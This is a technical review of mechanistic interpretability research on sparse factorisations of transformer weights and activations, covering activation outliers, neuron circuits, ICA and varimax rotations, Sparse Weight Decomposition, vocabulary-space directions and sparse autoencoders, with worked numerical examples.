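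Caples and Neuhaus (*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, 2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no per-weight scaling. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Both models reached the same loss, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, so a worse fit cannot explain the difference. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (*From Attention to Activation*, 2024) found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, tracks gradients in rotated coordinates and removed the outliers without hurting performance.

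Adam is probably not the only cause of outliers. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compares optimisers by the ratio of the largest activation to the median. It finds that the ratio is lowest with Muon, which treats rotated copies of a weight matrix alike, but that higher learning rates raise it with every optimiser. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Muon alone does not suppress outliers enough. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training eliminates them by combining Muon with a single gain per normalisation and an extra matrix after the embedding.

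Outliers make sparse factors over channels harder to interpret. Kaul and colleagues report that the same channels are extreme whatever the input, and that the largest weights are the ones acting on those channels. A penalised factor of a matrix that writes to the stream would therefore tend to select those channels first. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier channels are a meaningless by-product of the optimiser. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they have a function, which is to shrink the other channels. RMSNorm raises each 1 in the vector (0, 1, 1, 1) to 1.15, but shrinks each 1 in (30, 1, 1, 1) to 0.07. On that account, an outlier channel controls the scale of the other channels, so we learn little about a factor's content from finding one in it.

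Large values don't show whether a channel carries meaning. In November 2026, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this on 12 models from six families in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. For each channel in one model, they used some sentences to find the best-correlated channel in another, then measured that pair's correlation on other sentences. They repeated the test after random rotations. Between Pythia-160M and the other models, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original channels and 0.25 for rotated ones. The gap was small but positive for all 12 model pairs. They found similar gaps with brain responses to sentences and with linguistic features such as grammaticality and the emotional tone of words.

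In Pythia models, the gap grew during training from a non-significant 0.003 to 0.014. Linear readouts of the linguistic features also concentrated on fewer channels than after random rotation. But a rotation fitted to maximise the match beat the original channels in every model and on every target, mostly by a wide margin. De Varda and colleagues call the channels "partially canonical". They had to exclude the first token and some final tokens, whose huge activations inflated the results, so large activations can create part of such a gap.

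*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) emphasises how arbitrary the stream remains. When two models trained from different random seeds were aligned by their output directions, their intermediate concepts still lay in frames about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated frames would be. A gain of 0.02 in correlation is small enough to be compatible with this result. The channels of a typical language model are therefore not quite arbitrary, but a zero on a channel is very weak evidence that a mechanism does not use that channel.

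### Small circuits of neurons

The evidence for neurons is much stronger. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many units of Llama 3.1 8B are needed to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. They estimated each unit's effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form, kept the units with the largest effects, and set all others to their average values. Keeping only a perfect circuit would preserve the whole preference, and removing it would eliminate that preference.

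One study compared circuits made of several kinds of units, including neurons, the channels of the vector those neurons write to the residual stream, and the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with eight times as many directions as channels. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output channels. Since a single matrix maps the neurons to those channels, this comparison is close to a direct test of the choice of coordinates. The difference in size also explains why neurons looked worse than SAE features in earlier work, which used the output channels as the baseline.

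Circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features when effects were estimated with Integrated Gradients, the usual method. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to RelP, which replaces each nonlinearity with a linear approximation for the input at hand and needs one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were then enough for a nearly perfect circuit in a model with about 459,000 neurons. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion.

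In a second experiment, the researchers traced how the chat version of Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, 257 neurons had large effects. The researchers picked out 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name other states' capitals. Adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

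This is the best available support for sparse loadings over neurons, because it shows that a behaviour can depend on a tiny fraction of them. But Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their effects on particular inputs and did not factor any matrix. A set of 200 neurons spread over many layers may not correspond to any rank-one factor of one layer's weights. The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the preference. They excluded 12 neurons from the capitals circuits by hand. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A neuron in a small circuit can also be polysemantic and have unrelated functions on other inputs.

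### Letting the data choose the axes

An analyst can compute ordinary components and then rotate them instead of penalising the coefficients. Varimax, the classic method, rotates them to make the squared loadings within each component as unequal as possible. In the four-neuron layer, the SVD's input directions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Varimax turns them by 45 degrees into (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71). This finds the two pairs without a penalty to tune, and the rotated components still reproduce the matrix exactly.

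In *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding*, Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) describe how climate researchers use PCA followed by varimax to extract regional patterns from grids of measurements. Their method assumes that each measured variable depends on only one hidden variable, which fixes the rotation. Applied to neurons, this assumption would mean that no two mechanisms could share a neuron.

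Varimax changes how the components are mixed, but it still measures sparsity in the coordinates of the original variables. In the rotated version of the four-neuron layer, the SVD's directions already lie along single coordinates, so varimax leaves them unchanged. It has the same problem as an L1 penalty when applied to residual channels.

Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids this by using the scores across observations instead of the loadings across variables. It first rescales the principal component scores, which are already uncorrelated, to equal variance, and then rotates them to make them as independent as possible. In practice, it looks for scores whose distributions are far from normal, because a mixture of independent variables is usually closer to normal than the variables themselves. Rotating the residual channels beforehand doesn't change the scores that ICA looks for.

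Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to word embeddings. Many of the resulting axes had a recognisable meaning, and each word could be described by a few of them. "Ferrari", for example, scored high on an axis for cars and one for Italian things. They then ran ICA separately on 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages. After they matched the axes by correlation, words with the same meaning scored high on corresponding axes across languages. Principal components matched less well across languages. ICA axes also corresponded between two kinds of word embedding, and between image models and words.

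That agreement is evidence that the axes reflect structure in the data, because each language's rotation was fitted without the other languages' embeddings. But sparsity here means that each word uses few axes. An axis may still involve all 300 original dimensions, so ICA resembles an SAE more than sparse PCA. ICA also finds at most as many axes as there are dimensions, which is too few if features are in superposition. Researchers have since mostly used SAEs, which have no such limit. Newer results from de Varda and colleagues offer some support for rotation, since a single rotation fitted to 16 linguistic tasks together matched the features as well as separate rotations did. However, they fitted it using the tasks' labels, which ICA does not use.

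### Which side of each matrix can bear a penalty

In a transformer's weight matrices, a sparsity penalty has a clear meaning on neurons and on tokens, which the model receives and predicts as separate items, but little meaning on residual channels. The table lists the two sides of each matrix. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that contains the neurons.

| Matrix | One side | Other side | Side that can bear a penalty |
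|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key product of a head | channels of one token | channels of another token | neither |
| Value-output product of a head | channels read | channels written | neither |
| MLP input | channels read | neurons | neurons |
| MLP output | neurons | channels written | neurons |
| Embedding | tokens | channels written | tokens |
| Output head | channels read | tokens | tokens |

For an MLP output matrix W, PMD with a limit on the neurons alone searches for the sparse neuron direction v that maximizes the length of Wv. Rotating the stream by Q turns Wv into QWv, which has the same length, so the best v stays the same and only the dense output direction rotates. The same holds for matrices that read from the stream, once the analyst has multiplied the gains into the weights.

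However, sparse factors on the neuron side leave the row space, and deflation then creates artefacts. Limiting the number of channels instead would avoid that problem, but the resulting lists of channels would depend on an almost arbitrary choice of axes.

One remedy for the query-key and value-output matrices is to multiply them by the matrices on either side until both ends are neurons or tokens. For example, the product of a later layer's MLP input matrix and an earlier layer's MLP output matrix connects neurons to neurons. Rotations of the residual stream cancel in this product, so a sparsity penalty makes sense on both sides. However, the product covers only the direct path between the two layers and omits the normalisation, which rescales each token's vector by a different amount. Its rank is also no higher than the number of channels, so sparse lists on either side can lead to the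 same artefacts.

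## What have sparse factors of trained weights shown?

No published study appears to have run SPCA or PMD on the weights of a trained network to look for circuits. The closest evidence comes from studies that interpret the dense singular vectors of weight matrices, from a factorisation that caps the number of nonzero entries, and from methods that use sparsity to connect weights with words.

### Dense singular vectors

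Researchers began with image networks. A convolutional layer stores its weights as small filters that slide across an image. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) chose a matrix to factor by flattening each filter into one row, which makes each input-side singular vector a pattern in a small patch of the layer's input. Brown later reported that these vectors were at times easier to interpret than neurons, but that the strongest one was systematically harder. In VGG-16, an image classifier, it tended to encode something like fur or hair, a texture common to many classes.

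Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied the idea to language models in 2022. Multiplying a singular vector by the output head gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In the later layers of GPT-2, most of the leading vectors gave their highest scores to groups of related words, and random matrices produced no such groups. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues object that a list of the nearest tokens misses part of a vector's content.

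Later studies examined what singular vectors do when the model runs. In *Beyond Components* (2025), Ahmad, Joshi and Modi treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that is always 1, so that one SVD covers everything a head or an MLP matrix adds. They report finding separate computations inside single heads and MLPs on tasks such as indirect object identification (IOI), where a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, rank the factors of MLP matrices by how strongly an input activates each factor and how much that factor supports a chosen next token. A small set of top-ranked factors can recover the model's prediction. *Small Singular Values Matter* finds signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest.

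Singular vectors become arbitrary when two factors are equally strong. If the four-neuron layer lost its weak connections and kept only the two blocks of 3s, both factors would have strength 6. The SVD could then return the two blocks, the sum and difference of the two pairs of neurons, or any rotation in between, and every version would rebuild the matrix exactly. A sparsity requirement would select the two blocks. If the strengths are close but unequal, a small change in the weights can still rotate the vectors by a large angle.

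### Two sparse matrices in place of one

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, object to singular vectors for a different reason. Each one connects to nearly every input and output, so even a short list of factors describes a large circuit. Training a weight-sparse transformer avoids this, but they put its cost at 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a comparably capable dense model. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), looks for sparse factors in a network that already exists. With the input activations h written as a row, it solves

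```
minimise  average of ‖hW − hAB‖²   with  (nonzeros in A) + (nonzeros in B) ≤ K
```

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, a sparse rank-one factor. The unit reads from the inputs where its column is nonzero and writes to the outputs where its row is nonzero. Yan and colleagues state the budget K as a sparsity level. At 50%, A and B together have half as many nonzero entries as W.

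In the four-neuron layer, 50% sparsity allows eight nonzero entries, enough for both blocks of 3s because each needs two input entries and two output entries. Allowing 12 nonzero entries also makes room for the exact version with sparse inputs and dense outputs.

Unlike PMD, SWD limits the number of nonzero entries without shrinking them, and it fits all the units together, so there is no deflation to create artefacts. But the problem is NP-hard, and the solver, which Yan and colleagues took from work on model compression, only approximates the best answer. It alternates between updating A and B. Each update solves a regularised least-squares problem, sets all but the largest entries to zero, and carries a correction into the next round. Finally, it keeps the zeros in place and refits the remaining entries of one matrix.

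The solver ties the units to particular axes by starting one of the two matrices as the identity. For an MLP output matrix, each unit therefore starts as a single residual channel together with the largest weights into it. SWD also places some of its zeros over these nearly arbitrary channels, so rotating the residual stream would probably change its units, as it would PMD factors over channels.

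### Fitting the weights or fitting the outputs

The objective emphasizes the directions in which the layer's inputs are typically largest. Suppose an output has weights of 3 and 2 on two unrelated inputs whose typical sizes are 1 and 2, and the budget allows only one weight. A method based only on the weights would keep the 3, but SWD keeps the 2 because that connection typically contributes 4 to the output, compared with 3 for the other.

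Yan and colleagues also ran a version that uses no activations and minimises ‖W − AB‖² instead. They compared it with the activation-weighted version on the output matrix of the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. At 75% sparsity, the weights-only version had a relative error of 0.366, and the activation-weighted version had 0.415. Squaring these figures gives the share of squared weight that each leaves out, about 13% and 17%. But at high sparsity, the activation-weighted version raised the model's loss less, even though it reproduced the weights less accurately. This is direct evidence from a trained layer that explained squared weight is a poor guide to what the layer does.

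PMD uses the weights-only criterion, so the same problem would affect it. Putting the neurons' activations on a common scale first would correct part of the problem. Correlations between neurons are harder to account for, because doing so fully would mix the neurons' weights before PMD introduced any zeros.

Activation weighting has its own drawback, because the units then depend on the text used to fit them. However, Yan and colleagues fitted the layer-8 matrix at 50% sparsity with just 16,384 tokens, and replacing the original matrix raised the model's loss by only 0.0009.

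### Are the circuits really smaller?

The main claim for SWD is that its units give smaller circuits. Yan and colleagues tested this on IOI and three other tasks: completing a range of years with a later year, predicting argument names in a program's documentation, and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. They scored each unit by its activation times the gradient of the model's preference for correct answers, averaging only the positive values. They then ran two tests on new examples:

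- For sufficiency, they kept the highest-scoring units, set the others to their average activation, and measured what fraction of the preference remained.
- For necessity, they set the highest-scoring units to their averages and measured how far the preference fell.

SWD was compared with Transcoders, which are trained modules that reproduce a layer's output through sparsely active features, and with a variant of VPD, a parameter decomposition method. When the replacements had nearly equal loss, SWD reached the same sufficiency and necessity with fewer connections (nonzero entries of the selected units) on all four tasks. The result was the same in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and in one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, on the three tasks that suited those models. The Qwen3.5 comparison was less even because the VPD replacement and one of the Transcoders fell outside the limit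 for matched loss.

Counting connections gives SWD a head start, because its own constraint limits them. The sizes of the units in the GPT-2 matrix follow from the budgets that Yan and colleagues set:

| Unit | Neurons read | Channels written | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder feature or singular-vector pair | 3,072 | 768 | 3,840 |
| SWD unit at 50% sparsity, average | 1,344 | 192 | 1,536 |
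| SWD unit at 75% sparsity, average | 576 | 192 | 768 |
| One neuron of the original layer | 1 | 768 | 769 |

SWD circuits would therefore have 2.5 or 5 times fewer connections than the dense alternatives even if they needed as many units. The table also shows that these factors are far from the short lists that make sparse PCA attractive, since a list of 576 neurons is too long for anyone to interpret a unit by reading it.

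On the task with ranges of years, both effects contributed to a 15-fold difference in the number of connections. When unselected units were set to zero instead of their averages, SWD at 75% sparsity preserved the whole preference with 12,303 connections, while a Transcoder needed 184,320. The Transcoder's connections amount to 48 features, and SWD's to about 16 units of average size. SWD therefore needed about a third as many units, and each had about a fifth as many connections. This version of SWD raised the model's loss by 0.008, compared with 0.0005 for the Transcoder, so the two replacements were not equally faithful.

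Yan and colleagues also counted selected units directly, which removes that advantage. On the GPT-2 matrix, SWD still did better than the Transcoders and VPD. When they replaced the whole MLP of layer 8 instead of one matrix, results were mixed, and a standard Transcoder was competitive in several comparisons.

The most informative controls are two exact factorisations of the same matrix, one from the SVD and one built on random orthogonal output directions. Both were competitive with SWD in number of units on IOI, and on the documentation task when the required drop in preference was small. SWD needed fewer units in most other cases, so it keeps an advantage under the fairer count, but a smaller and less regular one. Random directions are not plausible parts of a mechanism, yet on IOI they gave circuits with about as few units as SWD, so a small number of units does not by itself show that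 those units are parts of a mechanism.

Small circuits are also easier to get when most of the network is left intact. With the weights-only version at 37.5% sparsity, three units were enough to keep 96% of the preference on the documentation task. But the other eleven layers and the attention in layer 8 were running in full, so the task may hardly depend on this matrix. Knowing how much the three units contribute would require measuring the preference that remains with no units at all.

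The comparisons don't include the model's own neurons as a baseline. By Yan and colleagues' way of counting, a neuron has 769 connections in this matrix, about the same as an average SWD unit at 75% sparsity, and the neurons reproduce the matrix exactly. Arora and colleagues had already found small circuits of neurons in Llama. SWD may do better than the SVD and the random directions partly because its units are closer to single neurons, and a neuron baseline would have tested that.

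Yan and colleagues also didn't factor an untrained or shuffled matrix, so there is no reference value for the relative error of 0.366. Keeping only the largest quarter of the entries in a matrix of normally distributed random numbers leaves a relative error of about 0.53. Two sparse factors could do at least as well, since one of them can be the identity, but how much better is unknown. We therefore can't tell from the 0.366 how much of the trained matrix's sparse structure came from training.

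### Replacing the whole model

Errors add up when SWD replaces many matrices. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with factors that had 26.77 million nonzero entries, about 32% of the original number. The loss on new text was 3.90. They then kept every zero in place and trained the nonzero entries on 16.4 million tokens, which lowered the loss to 3.44.

A weight-sparse model trained from scratch, with almost exactly the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. SWD used less than 1% as many tokens, but that count excludes GPT-2's original training text. The weight-sparse model was also only partway through its training schedule.

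On the year and pronoun tasks, the two models had circuits of broadly similar size. On IOI and the documentation task, removing units from the weight-sparse model had almost no effect on its preference for correct answers, or even increased it. This may be because the model had too little training to learn those tasks well. If so, the comparison shows more about the two models' abilities than about which kind of sparsity gives better circuits.

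The extra training also changes what the factors describe. Before it, A and B approximate GPT-2's weights. Afterwards, only the pattern of zeros comes from GPT-2, because training has adjusted the values to make a sparse model work. A circuit found in the trained factors therefore belongs to a new network, and someone would have to check whether GPT-2 has it too.

### What single units respond to

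Yan and colleagues tested whether the units had recognisable meanings by examining six from the year task, the two highest-scoring in each of layers 6, 8 and 10. For each unit, they collected the 20 passages on which it was most active from 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, and GPT-5.5 proposed a label. Four units responded to numbers, years or measurements, and the other two to punctuation and fragments of species names.

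This is weak evidence. Many of the quoted passages are about lobsters and contain phrases such as "carapace length of 80–85 millimetres", which would give many units numbers to respond to. A random sample of units from the same layers would have shown how common numerical labels are. The six units also ranked between 32nd and 129th out of 9,208, so the audit did not include the 31 units with the highest scores.

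Two experiments changed the model through a single unit. In the first, Yan and colleagues edited the original matrix using the neurons that one unit takes input from, to strengthen GPT-2's preference for "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". The preference rose by 0.22 from 3.26, with almost no effect on seven unrelated prompts. A randomly chosen unit gave a worse trade-off between the intended change and the side effects, but an edit built from the layer's actual activation on that prompt, with no sparsity, gave a better one.

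In the second experiment, removing one unit from an attention head's queries moved most of the head's attention to the first word of a sentence. Yan and colleagues chose this example as the clearest of 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and pair of units. The example shows that a sparse unit can control a head's behaviour, but not how often this happens.

The units are also not fully separate. In the layer-8 output matrix, the contributions of different units were nearly uncorrelated except in a few pairs, where the strongest correlation was 0.345. Interactions were common in the input matrix, where the units add up before the nonlinearity. Among the 128 most active units, the combined effect of two units typically differed from the sum of their separate effects by about 9% of the size of those effects, and by up to 22%.

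Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units are not unique and may change with the objective, the text, the starting point or the sparsity level. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) go further in *Weights Read and Write Features*, arguing that weights alone cannot determine which of many possible decompositions a model uses. They say that both SVD and SWD have limited interpretability, and their own method learns weight components together with activation features.

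### Directions that favour a few tokens

Unlike residual channels, tokens are coordinates in which a zero has a clear meaning. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) look for sparsity over tokens. Their method, ROTATE, starts from one neuron's weight vector and searches for nearby directions that strongly affect a few tokens and barely affect the rest, without using text or activations.

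ROTATE rewards high kurtosis in the token scores, rather than using an L1 penalty, and penalises distance from the neuron's own weights. The distance penalty is necessary because directions with high kurtosis exist whatever the neuron does, for instance close to the output vector of any single token. After finding each direction, ROTATE hides the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis and searches again, 50 times per weight vector.

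High kurtosis seems to reflect something learned. Kurtosis rose sharply early in the training of OLMo-2, a language model whose training checkpoints are public. Neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts also had unusually high kurtosis. The median one ranked above 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2, and above 95% in an OLMo model.

To test the directions, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write new text to match the description. In two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 46–71% of the descriptions produced text that activated the neuron more than unrelated text did. Descriptions from the SAE features closest to the same weights succeeded 33–49% of the time, and a random baseline 17–25%. On Gemma, two simpler methods that use only the weights did no better than chance. One was a standard ICA algorithm. The other, which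 is closer to sparse PCA, repeatedly took the neuron's top tokens and hid them. Its failure suggests that picking out the largest entries is not enough to find directions that pass this test.

Another test by Avrahamy and colleagues is less convincing. They assigned each input to the direction with which it had the largest dot product, then removed a direction from a neuron's weights. The neuron's activation fell close to zero on inputs assigned to that direction and stayed nearly unchanged on other inputs. Because of how inputs were assigned, removing an input's own direction was likely to cause the largest drop, whether or not that direction corresponded to a separate function.

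### Explaining singular vectors with a few concepts

Gentile and colleagues keep the singular vectors dense and apply sparsity only to their explanation. They study CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, placing pictures near their captions. They compute the SVD of the value-output matrix for every attention head in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder. These factors do not depend on the choice of residual axes, so the method avoids the main weakness of SWD. Each of the 64 heads has 64 factors, which gives 4,096 output vectors to explain.

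They project each vector into the shared space and approximate it as a sum of a few concepts with non-negative coefficients. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a collection of 1.35 million words and phrases. The standard greedy algorithm picks the concept most similar to the vector, refits the coefficients, subtracts the result, and repeats the search on what is left. Gentile and colleagues add a bonus for coherence:

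```
score of a concept = similarity to the unexplained remainder
                     + λ × average similarity to the concepts already chosen
```

With λ = 0.3, the five concepts for the first vector of one head were "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". The five for a vector from another head were "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which together suggest pairs of things.

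The bonus can hide a vector's second meaning. Suppose a vector consists of 0.97 times a direction for red and 0.24 times an unrelated direction for winter. Once the algorithm has chosen "red", only the winter part remains, and "winter" scores 0.24. A near-synonym with a similarity of 0.9 to "red" scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the algorithm chooses it instead, although it explains nothing new. The final list would be entirely about red, and the vector would look more specialised than it is.

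Gentile and colleagues asked a language model to rate how coherent each list was, and measured accuracy by the similarity between the vector and its reconstruction. Their algorithm gave more coherent lists than the version without the bonus, and more accurate lists than taking the most similar concepts. Because the bonus rewards coherence, a high coherence rating shows that the algorithm found related words, but not that the vector has a single meaning.

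The vocabulary is another limitation. ConceptNet gave more accurate reconstructions than three smaller vocabularies, the smallest with 3,498 descriptions. But a larger vocabulary will tend to approximate any vector better, even a random one, so the improvement doesn't show that the words match what the head does. A visual pattern without a name still receives a list of words. Accuracy and coherence both fell in earlier layers, and Gentile and colleagues suspect this is partly because those layers hold simpler visual features for which ConceptNet has few terms. Even with 50 concepts, the method could not reconstruct every vector.

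With non-negative coefficients, a list of concepts describes only one end of an output direction, but the head writes in that direction for some inputs and in the opposite direction for others. The SVD does not determine which end to explain, because reversing the signs of both vectors in a factor leaves the factor unchanged.

Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free because it finds the factors without activations. It does use some data, since it subtracts the average embedding of a large set of images to align the vectors with words.

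Editing the model gives better evidence that the explanations are informative. In the Waterbirds test, a model classifies birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, such as a land bird over water. Gentile and colleagues used a language model to read the factors' lists of concepts and mark those related to backgrounds or places, then set the strength of the marked factors to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% overall and from 47.9% to 70.6% in the worst-performing group. Removing the same number of factors at random lowered both figures. Removing whole heads, chosen with an earlier method that labels each head from its activations, gave 81.8% and 68.0%. The lists are therefore informative enough to identify factors that carry background information, even if they don't describe those factors completely.

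The same approach did little to stop CLIP from retrieving unsafe images and captions. Gentile and colleagues removed factors whose concepts were strongly related to violence, nudity and similar content, and reversed those that were moderately related. Given unsafe text queries, the edited model retrieved the matching safe item 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%. For unsafe image queries, the rate rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. A version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 46.3% for text queries and 62.3% for image queries.

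## What has the sparsity penalty done to features found in activations?

Sparse PCA suits activation matrices better than weight matrices, but no published study appears to have applied SPCA or PMD to language model activations or word embeddings. A few related methods limit the number of neurons in each factor, as sparse PCA does. Most of the research instead limits how many factors are active at once, and it provides much more evidence on how a sparsity penalty distorts the resulting features.

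### Factors with few neurons

*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) comes closest to sparse loadings. It records the activations of one MLP layer's neurons on a large set of tokens and factors the resulting table as X ≈ YZᵀ. Each column of Z is a pattern over neurons, and each row of Y gives the nonnegative strengths of those patterns on one token. The method keeps a fixed percentage of the entries in each column of Z, those largest in absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. Like USLPCA, it therefore limits the number of nonzero loadings without shrinking the ones it keeps, and it needs no deflation.

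Shafran and colleagues tested 100 patterns per layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each pattern based on the text where it was strongest. In most layers, over 75% of the patterns responded more to new sentences that fitted the description than to neutral ones. Published SAEs did about equally well. SAEs of the same size trained on the same data did worse, but Shafran and colleagues had trouble training them and expect that more tuning would help. Amplifying a pattern steered the model's text towards the described concept more effectively than amplifying an SAE direction.

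In their most informative experiment, Shafran and colleagues found that the patterns for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and that each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the other days' scores by between −1.7 and 0.6. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5, but lowered every other day by at least 2.2. Since each day's neurons serve as a control for the others, this is good evidence that short lists of neurons from a factorisation can have specific effects. We don't know how much the lists depend on the random starting values, because the researchers did not compare these systematically.

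### Penalising activity instead of entries

Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, keep the form of SPCA but move the penalty. They developed sparse component analysis (SCA) for recordings from animal brains and also applied it to an artificial recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself at each time step. Leaving out constant terms and a reweighting of time steps, its loss compares with those of SPCA and a standard SAE as follows:

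```
SPCA   ‖X − XBAᵀ‖² + λ·Σ‖βⱼ‖² + Σ λⱼ·‖βⱼ‖₁    with AᵀA = I
SCA    ‖X − XBAᵀ‖² + λ₁·‖XB‖₁ + λ₂·‖AᵀA − I‖²
SAE    ‖X − CDᵀ‖²  + α·‖C‖₁                   with C = ReLU(XE + b)
```

SPCA penalises the entries of B, so each score uses few neurons. SCA penalises the scores, XB, so each component tends to be active only part of the time but may involve every neuron. An SAE also penalises activity, as measured by its coefficients C. Its directions are the columns of D.

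The recurrent network had learned fifteen tasks, such as reporting the direction of a stimulus after a delay, or reporting the opposite direction. Individual units were typically active in many tasks. SCA found a component that tracked the relevant stimulus, another that reflected the coming response, and a third that changed suddenly at the signal to respond, in much the same way in every task. Ordinary principal components did not separate these roles so clearly. Earlier analyses of the dynamics of such networks support the result, since they found that the networks reuse a few computations across tasks. However, Zimnik and colleagues inferred the components' roles from when they were active.

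This kind of penalty can separate two computations only if they are often active at different times. Suppose two components are each active with strength 1 for 100 time steps, and they overlap for τ steps. The penalty on their scores is 200. If we replace them with their sum and difference, rescaled to length 1, each active step adds 1.41 to the penalty, whether one or both components are active. There are 200 − τ active steps, so the total is 1.41 × (200 − τ). This is below 200 once the overlap exceeds about 58 steps, and minimising the penalty then selects the mixtures over the true components.

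SCA's results also depend on its orthogonality term, which SAEs lack. When Zimnik and colleagues removed the term and asked for more components, the components they had already found split into several that pointed in increasingly similar directions.

### Shrunken features

Researchers applied sparsity penalties to word embeddings before they applied them to language models. Faruqui and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, rewrote word vectors as sparse combinations of a larger set of directions and judged that the top words of each direction formed clearer groups. The combinations were only relatively sparse, since three words for animals shared 102 active directions out of 500. *SPINE* (2017) used an autoencoder for the same purpose.

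Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the SAE loss above to the residual streams of small language models. They set E to the transpose of D and fixed the length of every direction at 1. Without the fixed length, doubling every direction and halving the coefficients would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

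The L1 penalty shrinks SAE coefficients much as it shrinks those in SPCA. Suppose an activation consists of one feature direction with strength s, and the SAE has learned that direction. If the SAE gives it coefficient c, the loss is (s − c)² + αc, which is smallest at c = s − α/2. Every active feature therefore loses the same amount. With α = 0.5, a strength of 4 becomes 3.75, 0.5 becomes 0.25, and 0.2 becomes zero. The first feature was 8 times as strong as the second but now appears 15 times as strong. Unlike PMD and SPCA, an SAE does not rescale afterwards, so its reconstructions are too small.

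A stronger penalty increases both the shrinkage and the number of missing features. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries trained with a larger penalty weight α reconstructed activations less accurately, and that edits made with them could not bring the model's predictions as close to a target.

Unlike sparse PCA's penalty, the SAE penalty does not depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the activations and the directions together changes neither the reconstruction error nor the coefficients, so the loss stays the same. An SAE therefore avoids the main problem with sparse factors over residual channels.

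Later designs removed most of the shrinkage by separating the choice of active features from the estimate of their strengths:

- Gated SAEs compute the two separately and apply the L1 penalty only to the part that makes the choice.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest coefficients on each input and set the others to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest k × b coefficients across a batch of b inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others.
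- JumpReLU SAEs leave every value above a learned threshold unchanged and set the rest to zero.

For example, a ReLU with an offset of −2 turns the values (5, 3, 1) into (3, 1, 0). A JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 gives (5, 3, 0), and so does TopK with k = 2. JumpReLU training still needs a penalty, but one common version levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it does little to shrink strong features. In all these designs, the researcher still has to decide how many features should be active, either directly or through a penalty.

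### Too few active features

In research on SAEs, L0 is the average number of features active on an input. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice, assuming that a lower value only reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show that setting L0 too low also makes the SAE learn the wrong directions.

One experiment used activations built from five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of features active at once, was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. A second SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct directions, but training mixed a positive amount of the first feature into the directions for the other four.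 When the correlation was −0.4, the amount was negative, and when there was no correlation, there was no mixing. Below an L0 of 1.7, the learned directions barely resembled the true ones.

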